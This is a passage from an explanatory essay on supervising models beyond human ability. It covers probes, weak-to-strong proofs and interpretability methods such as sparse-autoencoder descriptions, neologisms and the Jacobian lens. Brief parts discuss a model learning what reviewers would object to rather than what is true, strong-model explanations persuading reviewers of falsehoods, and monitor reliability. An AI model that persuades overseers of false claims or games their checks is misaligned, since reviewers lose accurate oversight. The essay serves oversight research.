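Since every "yes" is certainly correct, people can add the newly answered case to the easy set and run the method again, perhaps with a new predictor trained on different data. As long as they can always find a predictor that computes something useful for the enlarged set, the process continues until every case is answered. A small, narrow dataset would then be enough to answer the question in every case.

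The critics find this conclusion hard to believe, because extending a concept to unfamiliar cases often depends on what people want from it. Suppose a surgical robot turns a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog looks healthy, but it will starve because it can't digest any food on Earth. The same operation wouldn't harm a diamond in a vault. Labels for ordinary dogs and diamonds don't record this difference, and someone who has never heard of mirror-image molecules couldn't supply it. To stop extending "healthy" at the right point, a reporter would need information about human purposes that the dataset left out. The critics present this as a puzzle and don't claim to have proved that such a method is impossible.

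One reply is that the process could keep adding cases without ever covering them all. Suppose people can classify any text of up to 100,000 characters, and a method extends this to longer texts by deleting blank spaces from the end, one per round. Every round adds cases, but the process never reaches a long text that ends in a word. To avoid this, the method would have to resolve a fixed share of the remaining cases each round. At 10% per round, fewer than 1% would remain after 44 rounds, but assuming a fixed share is much stronger than assuming one new case per round.

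Other replies question whether repetition adds anything. If the first dataset and the predictor contain enough information to answer a case, a good enough method could answer it immediately, and if they don't, more rounds can't add it. The critics accept this but say it doesn't settle how much information a narrow dataset contains. It is also unrealistic to be certain that every added label is correct. If each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that 1,000 are all correct is only about 37%. Requiring several reporters to agree would reduce the errors, but reporters trained on the same easy cases may make the same mistakes.

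The reply most relevant to the reviewer is that many questions have clear answers that people can't work out. A reporter could give no answer on whether a mirror-image dog is healthy and still determine whether a program writes outside its allotted memory. Extending the concept of an out-of-bounds write to longer programs requires no new decision about what people value. "Safe" is less clear-cut, because whether a program's behavior is a flaw can depend on what its users need.

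A simpler objection to narrow datasets is that two concepts can agree on every easy case, so a method that must never be wrong has to refuse to answer whenever they disagree. The critics reply that this argument would also rule out ordinary learning. Labelled photographs of cats and dogs fit countless other distinctions, yet classifiers learn the intended one because training favors some concepts over others. For a linear probe, that preference depends partly on how strongly the model encodes each feature.

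It is hard to make a probe cautious in this way. Suppose it outputs a label only when all weights that fit the supervisor's labels produce the same one. In the two-feature example, the program with the undescribed flaw scores 1 − 2w1, and w1 can take any value, so the probe correctly abstains. In a layer as large as AlphaZero's, however, it would also abstain on any input whose activations lie even slightly outside the span of the labelled examples, which could be almost every new input.

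Limiting the size of the weights would let the probe answer more often. If the limit is less than 1.25 times the length of the shortest weight vector that fits, every permitted vector classifies the flawed program as safe, and the probe gives a confident wrong answer. With a larger limit, the probe gives no answer. The reviewer has no label that could show which limit to choose.

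## Directions that people cannot name

A reviewer whose labels fit several directions could try to choose between them by finding out what each one means. Labelling a direction, which means saying what it measures, is a different task from labelling an example as right or wrong, and people can often do one without the other.

In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game of Go where its 37th move surprised top players. According to *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, if a general idea lay behind the move, people have yet to understand it. They can't name whatever direction led AlphaGo to the move, even though anyone who knows the rules can label the finished game as won or lost. The reviewer with a million lines of code has the opposite problem, and can name the direction "this program contains a backdoor" but can't tell whether the program has one.

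### What fixes a target that nobody grasps

The proofs of weak-to-strong improvement require the target concept to have one correct answer for every input, but not to have a name. When people understand a concept, its meaning determines these answers, including the ones they can't work out. When nobody understands it, the target could instead be an outcome that people can check, the judgment they would reach with more time and help, or the model's own category.

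For code, a checkable outcome might be that nobody breaks into the program within five years. Without a time limit, people could refute the claim but not confirm it. The outcome also depends partly on luck, since attackers may overlook a program. The proofs still apply if the target is the average outcome for each program, because luck adds the same amount to the squared error of every function of the input.

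But this average is a different concept from safety, and it can be less linear. Let a be 1 if a program has no exploitable flaw and −1 if it has one, and let p be 1 if the program is widely used and −1 if it is obscure. Suppose that attackers break into 80% of widely used programs with a flaw and never bother with obscure ones. If the outcome is −1 for a break-in and 1 otherwise, its average is

0.6 + 0.4a − 0.4p + 0.4ap.

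The formula gives −0.6 for a widely used program with a flaw and 1 for every other program, so an obscure program with many flaws counts as safe. It also contains the product ap, which may have no direction even if a and p both do. Replacing "safe" with an outcome that people can check may therefore mean that the target is no longer linearly available.

Outcomes are better targets for the scientist because they can be well defined. For example, a drug either lowers average blood pressure in a trial of a stated design or it doesn't, so the chance that it will is a well-defined target. Claims that no feasible experiment could test have no such target. In Go, the result of the game defines the target "this move wins", but it doesn't define the idea behind AlphaGo's move.

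If the target is people's considered judgment, it depends on the procedure they use to reach that judgment. A reviewer who has a month and a course on timing leaks may reach different verdicts from one who has a year and a team of professional attackers. Charikar and colleagues' theorem holds for every target the student can express, so applying it doesn't require choosing between these procedures. In case A of the earlier examples, the gain is 0.09 whether the target is "safe" or "short".

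The guarantee helps people who can't decide which procedure is best. But the student gains just as much when measured against any mistaken belief it can express, so people can't use the guarantee to tell which function the student has learned.

The strong model's explanations could also persuade reviewers of something false, which would change their considered judgment and therefore the target. For scientific claims, this target may match the checkable outcome, because a scientist with more time would often run more experiments. If no amount of teaching could convey a concept, people might never reach a verdict, and the proofs would have no target.

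If the target is the model's own category and that category is a direction, linear availability is trivial, because the direction's score is correct by definition. The proofs apply, but they guarantee only closer agreement with the model. If the model groups programs by whether reviewers would object to them, the target is the reviewers' opinion. If it treats a false claim about a drug as true, "true" becomes the correct answer. This target is well defined but of little use to a reviewer who wants to know about the program itself or a scientist who wants to know about the drug.

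### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried to capture a model's own category in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They had Gemma, a language model from Google, write several answers to each instruction and score them. They added a new word to Gemma's vocabulary, meaning roughly "good by Gemma's standards", and trained only the list of numbers that represents this word.

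When they asked for answers that were extremely good in this sense, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. Gemma refused one request for an extremely "not good" tiramisu recipe on safety grounds, which fits the low scores it often gave its own refusals. People learned something about Gemma's standards from the new word, but only because they can recognize a refusal.

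Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words in Gemma for seven simple properties, such as flattery and short answers, then asked Gemma what each word meant. They tested each description by putting it into the prompt in place of the word and measuring the effect. On a scale where 0% is Gemma's usual behavior and 100% is the behavior in the training examples, the words averaged 92%, Gemma's longer descriptions 83%, and the first synonym it gave 25%.

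Some failures don't show in the averages. One word made Gemma use "like" far more often and scored 103%, but Gemma's description of it scored only 32%. Gemma could follow the word but not explain it, even though the property is easy to state in English.

A description can also work without making sense to people. Gemma produced "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. They could recognize this one because they had chosen the property it described. With an unfamiliar direction, nobody would know whether "lack" was a strange name for the right concept or the wrong name.

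### Automatic descriptions of features

Other researchers look for directions first and then try to describe them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. According to *DECODE* (2026), these dictionaries typically hold between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and researchers usually inspect only about a hundred by hand. For the rest, a language model reads the passages where a feature is most active and writes a description. Another model then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on new text.

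A description's score depends on the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) defines several. In "fuzzing", the second model must pick out the words on which the feature is active, and in "simulation" it must predict how strongly the feature responds to each word. A perfect score on either test is 1. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a feature whose description scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation.

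High scores don't even show that a feature reflects something the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the same process to language models with random weights. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well as those for trained models.

Descriptions also tend to capture what activates a feature better than how the feature affects the model's output. *FADE* (2025) measures both. Clarity measures whether text written to match the description activates the feature, and faithfulness measures whether strengthening the feature makes the described concept appear in the output. For one set of sparse-autoencoder features, clarity was 0.57–0.59 and faithfulness only 0.16–0.17. Larger dictionaries did not produce better descriptions, possibly because their features are more specific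 and harder to put into words.

Rare features seem the most likely place to find unfamiliar concepts, but some of them respond unreliably. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that some features that look interpretable on their strongest examples stop responding when those examples are paraphrased. Most of these features were rare.

Nobody can say how often feature descriptions are wrong overall, because there are no correct descriptions to compare them with. *DECODE* notes that different models often give contradictory descriptions of the same feature.

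In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation vector in ordinary text and another to rebuild the vector from that text. This method does not require correct descriptions. A good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the vector, but the text can still be false.

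*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on 40 conversations. The method ranked the true account of an activation above accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it gave only a weak signal when the alternative was an account of the same activation with one false claim. The text can thus identify an activation without accurately describing its content. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that changing the activations and observing how the model responds tests a description's accuracy more directly.

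### What a model is ready to put into words

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied which representations a model can report. Their method, the Jacobian lens, assigns a direction at each layer to every word in the model's vocabulary. It measures how a small change in the activations h at that layer affects the last layer's activations, at the same token and later ones, and averages this effect over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J. If γ(w) is the list of output weights for word w, then the word's score is, apart from a rescaling,

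γ(w)·(Jh).

This score is a weighted sum of the activations. A high score means the model is ready to use the word in a suitable context, even if it never does.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They had already derived a vector for each concept from the model's activations, which they split into a part made of 16 word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance. Yet when they replaced it with another concept's word part, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder.

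Most of what a model represents, even about an ordinary concept, is not in a form that it readily reports. About 25 word directions are active at a time, and they never explain more than 10% of the variation in the activations. At most about 15% of sparse-autoencoder features line up with a few word directions, excluding features that simply trigger the next word.

People may still be able to name the other 85%. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a feature for the first digit of a page range in an academic citation. Its word scores are unrelated to its meaning, but people can easily describe it from examples.

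A concept can also be linearly available without the model being ready to report it. Gurnee and colleagues built a linear probe for past tense and removed the part that overlapped with word directions. A past-tense sentence moved the probe's score by six standard deviations, but the word "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking.

Sometimes asking about a concept is enough to make it reportable. When Claude continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in the right places, but no numbers appeared among the lens's top words. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared and Claude usually answered correctly. A supervisor might learn more by asking about a property than by reading the words that appear during another task, but only if the supervisor thinks of the property first.

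An extension of the lens produces short phrases. For a faulty piece of code, it gave "delete keys while iterating," which would help a reviewer find the bug, but programmers already have words for that mistake. At some positions, the lens's top words made no sense to the researchers, who could not tell whether they were seeing noise, a concept without a one-word name, or something they had failed to recognize.

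### Whether supervision needs names

Training requires only correct outputs, so in principle people don't need to name the direction a model uses. For example, the networks that learned AlphaZero's concepts from its moves never received a description of them. Training on correct outputs is enough when people can check outcomes across the whole range where they will use the model. If the student network keeps winning games, people have little need to name the direction behind its moves.

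The case for naming directions is stronger when people can check only part of that range, because several directions may then fit the labels equally well. Someone who knew what each direction measured could reject the wrong ones.

However, a description based on examples has the same weakness as the labels. A language model that reads only programs a reviewer can check might describe both the "no exploitable flaw" direction and the "no known flaw pattern" direction as "safe code". A familiar name can also discourage further checking. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* gives the example of a "sentiment neuron", whose activity matched human judgments of sentiment reasonably well on one dataset. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim suggest naming it with a new word, as a reminder that it probably differs from sentiment in ways nobody has found.

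A name is most useful when it suggests a test. Suppose a direction is described as measuring whether the time a program takes to reject a password depends on how much of it is correct. A reviewer who had never heard of timing leaks could write two ten-line programs, one that stops at the first wrong character and one that always checks every character. Timing both would confirm that the leak is real, and running them through the model would show whether the direction separates them. The reviewer would then have correct labels for a kind of flaw they had previously called safe. Without the description, the reviewer wouldn't know which programs to write and might learn of the flaw only after someone had used it to break into a large program.
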